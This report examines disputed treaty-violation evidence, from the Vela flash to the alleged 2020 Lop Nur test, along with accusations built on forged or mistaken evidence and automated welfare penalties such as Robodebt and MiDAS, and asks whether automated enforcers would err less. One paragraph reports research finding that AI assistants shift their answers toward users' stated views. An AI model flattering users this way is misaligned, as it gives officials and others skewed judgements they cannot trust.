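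Later work has strengthened the case for a test. *Report on the 1979 Vela Incident* (Sublette, 2001) uses underwater sound to place the event near South Africa's Prince Edward Island. According to *The Vela Incident*, an article on Space.com, Wright and De Geer compared the flash with modern research on space dust and high-speed impacts and found it consistent with a nuclear explosion. They also noted that the Ruina panel had never modelled its meteoroid theory. In a 2018 companion paper, they cited radioactive iodine-131 found in the thyroids of Australian sheep. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so it must have been produced recently, but reactors and hospitals release it too. Its value as evidence depends on whether the wind could have carried fallout to those pastures, and Wright and De Geer argue that it could. Most recent reassessments favour a nuclear test, though no government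 has admitted to one.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–1989

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. A nationwide defence would need large radars that take years to build, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outwards. In July 1983 the United States detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia.

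Soviet officials did not deny building the Siberian radar, but said it would track objects in space, a purpose for which the treaty allowed large radars anywhere. Satellite pictures could show the radar's position and the direction it faced, but not its intended use. A secret 1984 American report concluded that the radar could not track space launches, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*.

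Under the ABM Treaty, American and Soviet delegations met privately in the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss ambiguous conduct and exchange information. The commission had no power to punish anyone. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2000) explains that most early American complaints concerned conduct that the treaty did not clearly allow or forbid, and that the two sides settled them by agreeing on more precise definitions. One agreement defined what counted as testing a radar or missile "in ABM mode".

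General Richard Ellis, the American delegate, told his Soviet counterpart on the commission that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the treaty. The commission was poorly equipped to settle the dispute. According to Everard's *Arms Control Discourse*, the Reagan administration greatly reduced its role between 1981 and 1985, while public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful talks harder.

In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of the US Congress visit the unfinished radar. The visitors thought it was more likely to be for early warning than for directing a missile defence. That made it less threatening, but an early-warning radar was still illegal at that site.

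At a review of the treaty in August 1988, the Soviet delegation refused to dismantle the radar. The United States said that new nuclear agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that it also considered declaring a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to leave the treaty. The U.S. government (1988) stated that American officials had by then been raising the violation for more than five years.

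Both governments also looked for a way to end the dispute without humiliating Moscow. The U.S. State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* suggested that the Soviet Union could dismantle the radar, reuse some of what it had built, and issue a joint statement with the United States about the treaty. Soviet leaders instead proposed an international space research centre and handed the site to the Academy of Sciences. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, an ambassador said the issue had become "very much a matter of 'face'".

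In October 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" of the treaty. His government had decided to dismantle it, and he said this gave the Soviet Union the moral right to demand answers about American radars in Greenland and England (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, 1989).

Six years of argument did the United States little harm, because the radar never went into operation. In the meantime the two countries signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles, and both stayed in the ABM Treaty. Patience was one reason for the outcome, but the United States also kept up the pressure throughout, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power two years after the discovery, wanted arms control more than he wanted the radar. His predecessors might never have admitted the violation.

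### A tremor in the Kara Sea, 1997

On 16 August 1997 seismometers recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where Russia has its nuclear test site. CIA analysts initially told senior officials that it was a nuclear explosion, according to RFE/RL. They had some reason for suspicion, because Russia was probably conducting weapons-related experiments on the island that month. Such experiments are legal if they involve no nuclear explosion.

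According to the Arms Control Association, the US government publicly described an event with "explosive characteristics" and said it had reached no conclusion. Russia's atomic energy minister called the event an ordinary earthquake, and Russia demanded an apology.

The tremor's location was soon evidence against a nuclear test. The gap between the arrival of an event's fast P waves and its slower S waves grows with distance, so seismologists can use it to estimate how far away the event was. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* compares this gap at one station with the gaps from past Russian nuclear tests and places the tremor at least 80 km east of the test site. Adding data from a second station put it beneath the Kara Sea, more than 100 km from the site. Ringdal (1997), of the Norwegian monitoring institute NORSAR, wrote that the institute had "very quickly" confirmed such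 a location beyond doubt.

The US government took more than two months to rule out a nuclear test, according to Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). A panel of experts decided that the tremor was not nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated to the work on Novaya Zemlya. In *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, Richards and Kim (1997) praised the technical systems but thought the American agencies could have done better. The delay fits that criticism, because the useful data existed within days.

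The panel did not decide between an earthquake and a conventional explosion. The usual view now is that the event was an earthquake, and the ratio of P to S waves supports this. Seismologists have disputed how much that ratio can prove. Ringdal and Kremenetskaya (1999) re-examined claims that it allowed a confident verdict and reported that small events in the region were very difficult to classify. Russia's innocence did not depend on the answer, since a secret nuclear test beneath the open sea, so far from the test site, was hardly plausible.

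### Enriched uranium in Iran, 2003–2005

IAEA inspectors look for secret nuclear work by wiping surfaces with cloth and analysing the dust, particle by particle. In 2003 they found particles of highly enriched uranium, some at weapons grade, on centrifuge parts at Natanz and at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Iran, which had declared no such material, said the parts were already contaminated when it bought them from middlemen. The United States alleged that Iran had enriched the uranium itself.

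Iran's behaviour made its explanation harder to believe. It refused to allow sampling at Kalaye until August 2003, by which time it had considerably altered the building, according to the Arms Control Association. In October, after the IAEA presented its results from Kalaye to Iranian officials, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium, which it had earlier denied.

The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that investigators had traced the parts to the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, and that the contamination appeared to match uranium from Pakistan. To check this, they needed particles from Pakistan's equipment. Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, kept inspectors out of its plants and at first resisted handing over samples, according to the Los Angeles Times (2005). Iran therefore could not prove its explanation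 without help from Pakistan, which had its own secrets to protect.

In August 2005 a Western diplomat told the Associated Press (2005) that the tests had traced the highly enriched uranium to the imported equipment. The next month the IAEA said, more cautiously, that the results tended, on balance, to support Iran's account of most of those particles.

Iran had nonetheless broken its safeguards agreement by hiding nuclear work from the agency for years, and the Board of Governors found it non-compliant that September. The weapons-grade particles had suggested a far more serious violation than the agency could establish.

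### Two small events near Lop Nur, 2020

On 6 February 2026 Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The evidence made public was a magnitude 2.75 signal recorded by a test-ban station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from China's test site at Lop Nur. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

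The test-ban organisation did not endorse the accusation. Its head, Robert Floyd, first said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. Eleven days later, he said in a statement (CTBTO, 2026) that stations had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below about 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent, the smallest nuclear test the network can identify, so the data could not establish their cause.

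The American case depends on *decoupling*, a way of muffling an underground test. An explosion in solid rock crushes and pushes the rock around it, producing strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, the pressure spreads over the walls, so the rock moves much less. In 1966 the United States exploded a small nuclear device in a salt cavern left by an earlier test, and the signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid salt.

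Decoupling, or muffling an explosion in an underground cavity, is difficult to do well. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) estimates that a one-kiloton test would need a cavity about 20 metres in radius. Muffling works best in a spherical cavity, and chemical explosions in tunnel-shaped cavities have reduced the signal by a factor of only five to ten. Radioactive gas may also escape unless a thick layer of salt contains it.

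*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, sets out the argument against China. The State Department estimated the explosion at 10 tonnes if it took place in solid rock. If it took place in a cavity that muffled the seismic signal by a factor of 20 to 40 (decoupling), the yield would be 200 to 400 tonnes, too large for the non-nuclear experiments that the test ban permits. SWP also thinks the second signal could have come from the cavity collapsing after the explosion.

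The estimate is very uncertain. With Kitov's factors for tunnels, 10 tonnes would rise to only 50 to 100 tonnes. Weitz's *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations* starts from about five tonnes, which would halve every figure. The larger numbers also assume a decoupled explosion, so they are not evidence of one. SWP itself calls the evidence inconclusive but considers the accusation serious, partly because China has offered no convincing alternative explanation.

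The published positions don't clearly point to the test site either. SWP places the event beneath it, but *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese institute JIIA, notes that the CTBTO's coordinates are well over 100 km away. The coordinates of the two events are also about 60 km apart, whereas a cavity collapse would occur at the site of the explosion. Positions for such weak events can easily be wrong by tens of kilometres, so these discrepancies do not rule out a test.

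Other specialists have been cautious. Ben Dando of NORSAR told NPR that the ratios of the waves were consistent with an explosion, but that a weak signal at one station could have had a natural cause. Christopher Wright, who had argued that the Vela flash was nuclear, was more sceptical this time. He said in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) that a chemical explosion of a few tonnes could have produced the signal, and that nothing published established that the event was an explosion, that it was nuclear or that it happened at the test site. Satellite pictures neither supported nor disproved the accusation, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

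Kitov searched the old data again for signals resembling those of 76 earlier events in the region. He found 30 small events over three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred at the same times of day, which suggested that they came from mining and other industry. His results did not identify a nuclear test, but the method finds only events close to a known one, so it could miss a test in a new place. No analyst had reviewed the 30 events.

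A larger, magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nur in February 2022 was easier to judge. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, found that its seismic waves resembled those of past earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests.

China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said Washington was inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. The United States had a possible motive for doing so, since President Trump had announced in October 2025 that American testing would resume. China had a motive to test, because it is enlarging its arsenal and has carried out only 45 acknowledged nuclear tests, against more than 1,000 by the United States. Neither motive is much evidence of what caused the 2020 seismic event.

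Better evidence may exist. Paul Richards, the seismologist who had written about the Kara Sea tremor, told *Science* that China's earthquake network must have recorded the events, and urged China to share the data. The United States could reveal any intercepted conversations or air samples it holds. Inspectors could look for underground cavities and damage, but only once the treaty is in force.

On 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives with radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect decoupled tests (Reuters, *US says it conducted experiment*; Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). Better models could help analysts reassess the 2020 signal, but they cannot replace the missing recordings. More than six years after the events, nobody outside the governments concerned can say with confidence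 what they were.

### What a fixed rule would have done

Suppose each treaty had told an automated enforcer to impose a penalty as soon as an approved source reported a listed violation.

| Signal | Likely result at first detection | Present view |
|---|---|---|
| Vela flash | A nuclear test with no identified culprit | Probably a test, with the culprit unproven |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | A violation, if the rule ignored the declared purpose | A violation |
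| Kara Sea tremor | A nuclear test by Russia, if the rule accepted the CIA's first assessment | No nuclear test, probably an earthquake |
| Iranian particles | Secret production of weapons-grade uranium | Mostly imported contamination, alongside other violations |
| Lop Nur events | No alert | Unresolved |

The Vela satellite could not locate the flash precisely, so an automated enforcer would have had to guess who was responsible or do nothing. Underwater sound later suggested a position. If the enforcer had then blamed the nearest state, it would have blamed South Africa and missed Israel, if Israel was responsible.

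A simple rule about location would have identified the Krasnoyarsk radar as a violation in 1983, six years before the Soviet Union admitted it was one. A prompt penalty might have stopped construction, or it might have wrecked the treaty while Soviet leaders were still defending the radar. If the rule had included the treaty's exception for space tracking, the enforcer would have had to judge the radar's purpose, and the Soviet Union could have delayed a finding by claiming that the radar was for space tracking.

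The Kara Sea case would have been the clearest false positive and the easiest to avoid. Requiring data from several stations and a location close to the test site would probably have cleared Russia within days. Waiting a few days would not have helped in the Iran case, because the particles were real, the laboratory had measured them correctly, and the explanation depended on samples from Pakistan that took two years to arrive. Iran had broken the rules, but the enforcer would have punished it for something it had probably not done.

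The signal at Lop Nur was below magnitude 3.5, the minimum for an event to be considered by the test-ban organisation's screening program. Lowering the minimum enough to cover it would also have included the region's other small events. If the three days Kitov studied were typical, there are about ten of those a day, or more than 3,600 a year.

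## Accusations built on mistaken or forged evidence

The five disputed signals were real, whatever caused them. Governments have also made public accusations based on laboratory errors, an informant's lies and forged letters. An automated enforcer would depend on the same kinds of sources. But these cases are also one of the better arguments for automation, because officials often wanted the accusations to be true.

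### Yellow rain in Laos and Cambodia

On 13 September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, said the United States had physical evidence that the Soviet Union and its allies had attacked people in Laos and Cambodia with *mycotoxins*, poisons that moulds produce. Such attacks would have broken the 1925 Geneva Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention. The charge began with accounts from refugees, mostly Hmong villagers from Laos, many of whom had fought on the American side in the Vietnam War. They described aircraft spraying a yellow liquid that fell like rain, and some handed over leaves with yellow spots.

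Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, show how poorly American officials tested refugees' accounts of yellow rain attacks. In October 1979 a US Army team arrived with a questionnaire that began by asking about the refugee's health before "this incident". The team's interpreters selected only people who said they had witnessed an attack. Tucker (2001), in *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*, reports that nearly all the accounts from Laos came from two camps run by former Hmong army officers.

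In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in military intelligence, noticed that the reported symptoms resembled poisoning by trichothecenes, a family of mycotoxins. A University of Minnesota laboratory then reported finding three trichothecenes in a leaf sample from Cambodia. A chemist at Rutgers University also reported positive results, but the Minnesota laboratory did almost all the analyses behind the American charge. It had published more than twenty papers on trichothecenes in the previous four years, so traces from its earlier work could have contaminated the samples.

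Other laboratories could not reproduce the findings. The US Army's chemical laboratory tested 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks and found no trichothecenes in any of them. British, Swedish and French defence laboratories found none either. The Minnesota laboratory had reported 143 parts per million of one toxin in a yellow sample from Laos, but the American and British laboratories found none in their portions, though their tests could detect as little as a few parts per million.

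The blood and urine tests were weak evidence too. The Minnesota laboratory reported toxins in nearly 40% of about 80 samples from alleged victims. A 1987 military intelligence report, cited by Meselson and Robinson, lists positive results for 24 (16%) of 146 people whom investigators had chosen as controls. At face value, a positive result was only about 2.4 times as likely in an alleged victim as in a control. The army found in monkeys that a blood test for this kind of poisoning was useful only for the first six hours, but most refugees gave samples weeks after the supposed attack.

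In January 1982 a British government scientist looked at the yellow material under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. American officials maintained the charge and suggested that the Soviet Union had added pollen to carry the toxins into victims' lungs. Watson called the result a "very clever, clever mixture". But Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plants common in the region and that no two spots contained the same mix. The grains were also hollow, as pollen is after bees digest it.

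In March 1984 the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson and two bee specialists watched wild honeybees in Thailand drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. The bees flew too high for people below to see them easily. Villagers in eastern China had mistaken the same kind of shower for poison in 1976, and Chinese scientists published the explanation in 1977.

A joint State and Defense Department team meanwhile questioned the refugees again. One man who had claimed to see six deaths "with his own eyes" now said that others had told him about them. A resistance leader had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly happened, but had never seen one. In November 1985 the team told Washington that the information was too incomplete or implausible to support a conclusion. The government never published that judgement. According to *Yellow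 Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987), it repeated the charge in its reports to Congress on Soviet treaty violations from 1984 to 1987. It has never formally withdrawn the charge.

Meselson and Robinson are parties to this dispute, and some specialists still disagree with them. In 2007 Katz and Singer reviewed a large body of declassified evidence in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* and concluded that it "strongly supports" the use of chemical or biological weapons, though not definitively. Tucker reports a US Navy experiment in which trichothecenes vanished from leaves in less than a week. This might explain why later tests found none, but it doesn't confirm that the toxins had been there. Defenders of the charge also asked why bees would defecate only on rebel villages, but the showers also fell in China, where there was no rebellion. Bee droppings explain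 the yellow spots well, but they don't rule out that some refugees were attacked with something else.

### A soil sample from Khartoum

On 20 August 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, the United States destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles. Officials said the factory made an ingredient of the nerve agent VX for Osama bin Laden. Their physical evidence was one soil sample that an agent had secretly collected nearby. It reportedly contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX.

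Tucker writes that no laboratory in a neutral country had confirmed the result, and that nobody had analysed control samples to rule out a pesticide residue or other contaminant, or verified who had handled the soil. There was time for at least some of these checks. According to *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999), the agent supposedly collected the sample two months before the strike, and a laboratory analysed it a month later.

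Investigators working for the factory's owner found no sign of secret activity. In 1999 the United States unfroze the owner's bank accounts but did not admit a mistake. He sued, and in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because it would not review the president's decision to attack. The strike was a response to terrorism, not a treaty penalty, but it resembled one in that a laboratory reported a positive result and the punishment was over before anyone outside the government could question that result.

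### Iraq's missing weapons

Before invading Iraq in March 2003, American and British leaders cited several kinds of evidence that it was still developing banned weapons. One was a set of documents about a uranium sale by Niger to Iraq. Italian intelligence began describing their contents to the CIA in late 2001, and copies reached the American embassy in Rome in October 2002. A State Department analyst soon suspected that they were forged. The United States gave the documents to the IAEA only in February 2003, after the agency asked for evidence, and warned it that they might not be genuine.

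The IAEA exposed the forged Niger documents within about a month. Voice of America reported that its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that inspectors had compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with the Niger government's own correspondence. One letter, dated 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. On 11 March, the CIA accepted in a secret note, *Iraq’s Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), that the documents were not authentic. The invasion of Iraq began nine days later. Britain said it had separate intelligence that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, and a British inquiry accepted this in 2004.

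Iraq had ordered tens of thousands of aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy thought they were for artillery rockets, because their dimensions matched those of a rocket Iraq already made. ElBaradei reached the same conclusion, but Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the centrifuge claim to the Security Council on the same day, according to Democracy Now! (2003).

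A presidential commission found in 2005 that virtually all the intelligence on Iraq's alleged mobile germ-weapon laboratories had come from an Iraqi engineer in Germany code-named Curveball. German intelligence passed on his reports but would not let American intelligence officers question him before the war. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council in February 2003 that other sources supported the story. American military intelligence had already labelled one of those sources a fabricator, but his report stayed in circulation.

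Satellite pictures should also have raised doubts, because they showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the trucks had used. But analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. In 2011 Curveball, whose real name is Rafid al-Janabi, admitted to the *Guardian* that he had invented the story.

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no militarily significant stockpiles of chemical weapons. It found no mobile germ-weapon laboratories. Soldiers did find thousands of chemical shells left over from before 1991. Officials had reason to suspect Iraq, which had hidden weapons programmes before and had obstructed inspectors for years, but they let that history make up for weak evidence about what Iraq was doing in 2003.

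### Charges that somebody fabricated

In early 1952, during the Korean War, North Korea and China accused the United States of dropping insects infected with plague and other diseases. They presented insects, laboratory results and confessions by captured American airmen, who retracted them after their release. An international commission led by the British biochemist Joseph Needham accepted the charge, but it relied heavily on evidence from its hosts. North Korea and China would not let the Red Cross investigate.

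In January 1998 a Japanese newspaper published extracts from 12 Soviet documents that contradicted the charge that the United States had used biological weapons in the Korean War. According to one, North Koreans and Soviet advisers had prepared two false sites of infection before a group of foreign scientists arrived. In another, from May 1953, the Soviet leadership called the accusations "fictitious". A researcher had copied the documents by hand, and nobody has published the originals, so a few historians still dispute them. A posthumous essay by Wu Zhili, the Chinese army's chief medical officer in Korea during the war, supports them. It describes the affair as a false alarm that began when soldiers found insects on the snow. The accusations may therefore have started as an honest mistake, with evidence fabricated later.

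Russia made a similar charge in March 2022, soon after it invaded Ukraine, when it claimed that American-funded laboratories there were developing biological weapons. The United States had openly funded the laboratories for years to secure dangerous pathogens and monitor disease. Russia published Ukrainian orders to destroy pathogens and presented them as proof of a cover-up. The World Health Organization said it had advised Ukraine to destroy dangerous samples so that the fighting could not release them.

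The UN's disarmament chief said the organisation knew of no such weapons programme. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention discussed the charge in September and reached no agreement. Russia then asked the Security Council to set up an investigation, the first use of the Convention's complaint procedure. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal failed, so no international team tested the claim on site.

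On 29 December 2025 Russia said Ukraine had sent 91 drones to attack one of President Vladimir Putin's residences, near Valdai. Putin told President Trump, who at first said he was "very angry". Ukraine denied it. Russia's defence ministry later published a map of the drones' supposed routes, but did not explain how it knew the target of drones it had shot down hundreds of kilometres from the residence, according to UNN's *Trump was informed after a CIA assessment that Ukraine did not attack* (2026).

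The CIA concluded that Ukraine had not targeted Putin's residence, American officials told CNN. Russian military intelligence then gave the United States a drone's controller and what it called decrypted routing data, as the Kyiv Independent's *CIA rejects Putin's claim of Ukrainian attack on his residence* (2026) reports. On 4 January Trump said that "something" had happened near the residence but he did not believe the strike had taken place, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump says doesn’t believe Ukraine struck Putin residence* (2026).

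The public evidence does not establish that anyone aimed drones at the residence. The routing file came from Russia, which had held the wreckage for days and could have altered the file. The CIA has not published its evidence. Lenta.ru's *Украину обвинили в попытке уйти от ответственности за атаку на резиденцию Путина* (2026) shows that Russia still maintained the accusation in August 2026. In November 2026 the American envoy Jared Kushner said that peace talks had stalled after the accusation, according to Meduza's *Kushner blames stalled peace talks on alleged Ukrainian attack on Putin’s residence* (2026).

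### How weak evidence came to look strong

*Circular reporting* occurs when one source reaches an analyst by several routes and looks like several sources. The Niger story reached Washington first as an Italian intelligence report and later as documents, but the report was based on those same forged documents. Suppose an accusation has a 10% chance of being true, and a report of it is three times as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability to 25%. Three independent reports raise it to 75%, but three copies of one report should leave it at 25%.

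The accusers relied partly on prior belief when they should have relied on evidence. It is reasonable to suspect a state that has cheated before, and Bayes' rule allows for that suspicion in the starting probability. The error is to count it again when interpreting each new fact. American officials believed that the Soviet Union was waging toxin warfare, so they interpreted pollen as part of the weapon.

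Officials also treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment. When reports of yellow rain declined in 1983, the Reagan administration said that American pressure had made the Soviet Union stop. Officials interpreted Curveball's wall and Ukraine's destroyed pathogens in a similar way. A failed search should always lower suspicion at least a little if a successful one would have raised it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a state is hiding a weapon, and inspectors would find a hidden weapon 60% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that the state is hiding one falls to 29%.

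### Would a machine have resisted the pressure?

A rule-bound machine has no political motive for making an accusation, such as winning an election or embarrassing a rival. It could require the same confirmation whoever was accused, and lower the probability of a violation as soon as a piece of evidence was discredited. Tucker notes that policymakers tend to disregard the caveats in intelligence reports. A machine could keep them, including the Energy Department's dissent about the aluminium tubes. But it would still depend on the information people gave it.

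| Accusation | Error that a good rule could prevent | Error that could still enter through the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow rain | Relying on one laboratory | Leading questions and unpublished negative results |
| Al-Shifa | Acting on one sample without controls | A second laboratory testing the same contaminated soil |
| Niger documents | Accepting letters without comparing them with genuine ones | The forgery's contents arriving as an ally's intelligence report |
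| Aluminium tubes | Ignoring specialists who disagree | A biased choice of specialists |
| Curveball | Counting an uncorroborated witness as proof | Secret reports that hide their common source |
| Korean War | Relying on evidence that only the accuser has handled | Faked sites that the accuser shows to visiting experts |
| Ukrainian laboratories | Treating a laboratory as proof of a weapon | Misleading labels on ordinary research |
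| Putin's residence | Acting without independent flight data | A routing file that the accuser has altered |

Several of these rules are ordinary good practice that a council of diplomats could also adopt. The machine's advantage is that nobody could waive them during a crisis, but it would also be hard to add a check its designers had forgotten, such as looking at the yellow spots under a microscope.

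Political pressure could also shift to an automated system's inputs. Meselson and Robinson learned of the field team's doubts about yellow rain only from declassified telegrams. Official publications in the 1980s repeated the charge year after year and gave no sign of those doubts. A system trained on official judgements would have learned to classify yellow rain as a genuine violation.

The machine's settings can also bias it against the accused state, even if it applies Bayes' rule correctly. In the example of the failed search, the probability of a hidden weapon fell from 50% to 29% because inspectors had a 60% chance of finding one. If the designers assume that the state hides weapons so well that inspectors would have only a 5% chance, finding nothing lowers the probability to just 49%, because inspectors would probably have missed a hidden weapon anyway.

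Katz and Singer wanted to make such assumptions visible so that critics could challenge them, and suggested using AI to extract information from large collections of documents. This would help investigators compare hundreds of interviews, but it would not correct unreliable testimony. The early yellow rain interviews gave exact dates for many attacks. When the later team questioned three families from neighbouring houses, the families could not agree on the date of one attack to within four months. Software would have extracted the exact dates correctly, but might then have falsely matched them to records of military flights.

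A language model's answers may shift toward what its user appears to believe. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants and found that all of them tended to adjust their answers to a user's stated views. An official who asked such a model to find evidence of a violation might get a more damning answer than one who asked whether a violation had occurred. Using fixed questions would reduce this problem, but governments would have to agree on them.

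They could at least do so before anyone knew who would be accused. A state that might be either accuser or accused has reason to want fair rules, although a powerful state that expects to supply most of the intelligence may prefer rules that favour accusers.

The treaty could forbid a finding that rests only on evidence from the accuser. Such a rule would have blocked most of these charges, but ignoring accusers altogether would miss real violations. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group hostile to the government revealed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA used the tip as a reason to ask for access, and its inspectors visited the plant in February 2003.

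## Automatic penalties on wrong data in welfare systems and smart contracts

Even if a rule requires an accuser to confirm its evidence, a machine applying the rule will impose a penalty when wrong data pass the check. Two welfare systems have used wrong data to penalize people who claimed benefits, and programs that handle cryptocurrency have paid out large sums based on misleading prices.

### Robodebt

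From July 2015 to November 2019 the Australian government used an automated system, later nicknamed Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's income figures covered longer periods. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the system divided those figures evenly across the fortnights and compared the results with the earnings the person had reported.

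Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. Many people on welfare have casual or irregular work, so the error was predictable. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* recounts that Peter Whiteford, a professor who later analysed the scheme's data for a public inquiry, warned about the error in 2017.

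The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. The government asked people to explain the discrepancy and, if they did not give enough information, treated it as a debt without showing that one existed. It then took the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme covered payments going back to 2010–11, so some people would have needed payslips that were years old.

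The government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It later admitted that debts based only on averaging had no proper legal basis. Those 433,000 people made up about two-thirds of the 648,000 in the class action that followed. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), officials had calculated the debts of most of the others from payslips and bank statements. Some of the system's alerts therefore pointed to real overpayments.

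In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services doubted that averaging was lawful, and a policy adviser wrote that the resulting debts might be wrong. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. A tribunal then repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, and by the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, but the government kept it for almost three more years.

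In July 2023, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to demand evidence, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. When a judge approved the first settlement in 2021, he had seen little evidence that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. The Commission later made thousands of documents public, and these supported a claim that some officials had known or had been recklessly indifferent. A wrongly accused state could also struggle to prove an error if the proof were in its accuser's files.

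The 2021 settlement was for A$112 million, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. In June 2026 the court replaced it with a larger one, under which the government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. People who had repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without giving evidence, or ask for an individual assessment that may bring more. If a debt contributed to someone's death, relatives who developed a psychiatric illness as a result can also claim. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, which is about the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements.

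The compensation process is still under way. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the company that helped fund the case went to an appeals court over its own payout in August 2026. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that victims should receive their money before the end of 2026, but the court estimated February 2027 for the fixed payments and July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began, for the individual ones.

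### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. In about 40,000 cases, the computer made the fraud finding by itself. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the agency could then demand the benefits back with penalties of up to four times the amount. The agency could also seize wages and tax refunds.

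Part of the bad input again came from averaging. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over all the weeks, so a person who worked in January and claimed benefits in March would seem to have worked while claiming. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in one batch of cases to this practice, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed.

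Published error rates for MiDAS range from 44% to 93%, because they cover different cases.

| Fraud findings examined | Number | Share not upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals decided by judges, from the state auditor's 2016 report | Not given | 92% |
| First batch of computer-only findings that the agency reviewed | 22,427 | 93% |
| All computer-only findings that nobody had appealed | 40,195 | 85% |
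| Findings in which an investigator was also involved | 22,589 | 44% |

The auditor's figure comes from people who chose to appeal, who may have had stronger cases than the rest. It also counts findings that judges modified or sent back. The 93% comes from the agency's first batch, which the Associated Press reported in January 2017. The 85% comes from the final review, Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and is the best estimate for the computer working alone because it covers a whole group of cases.

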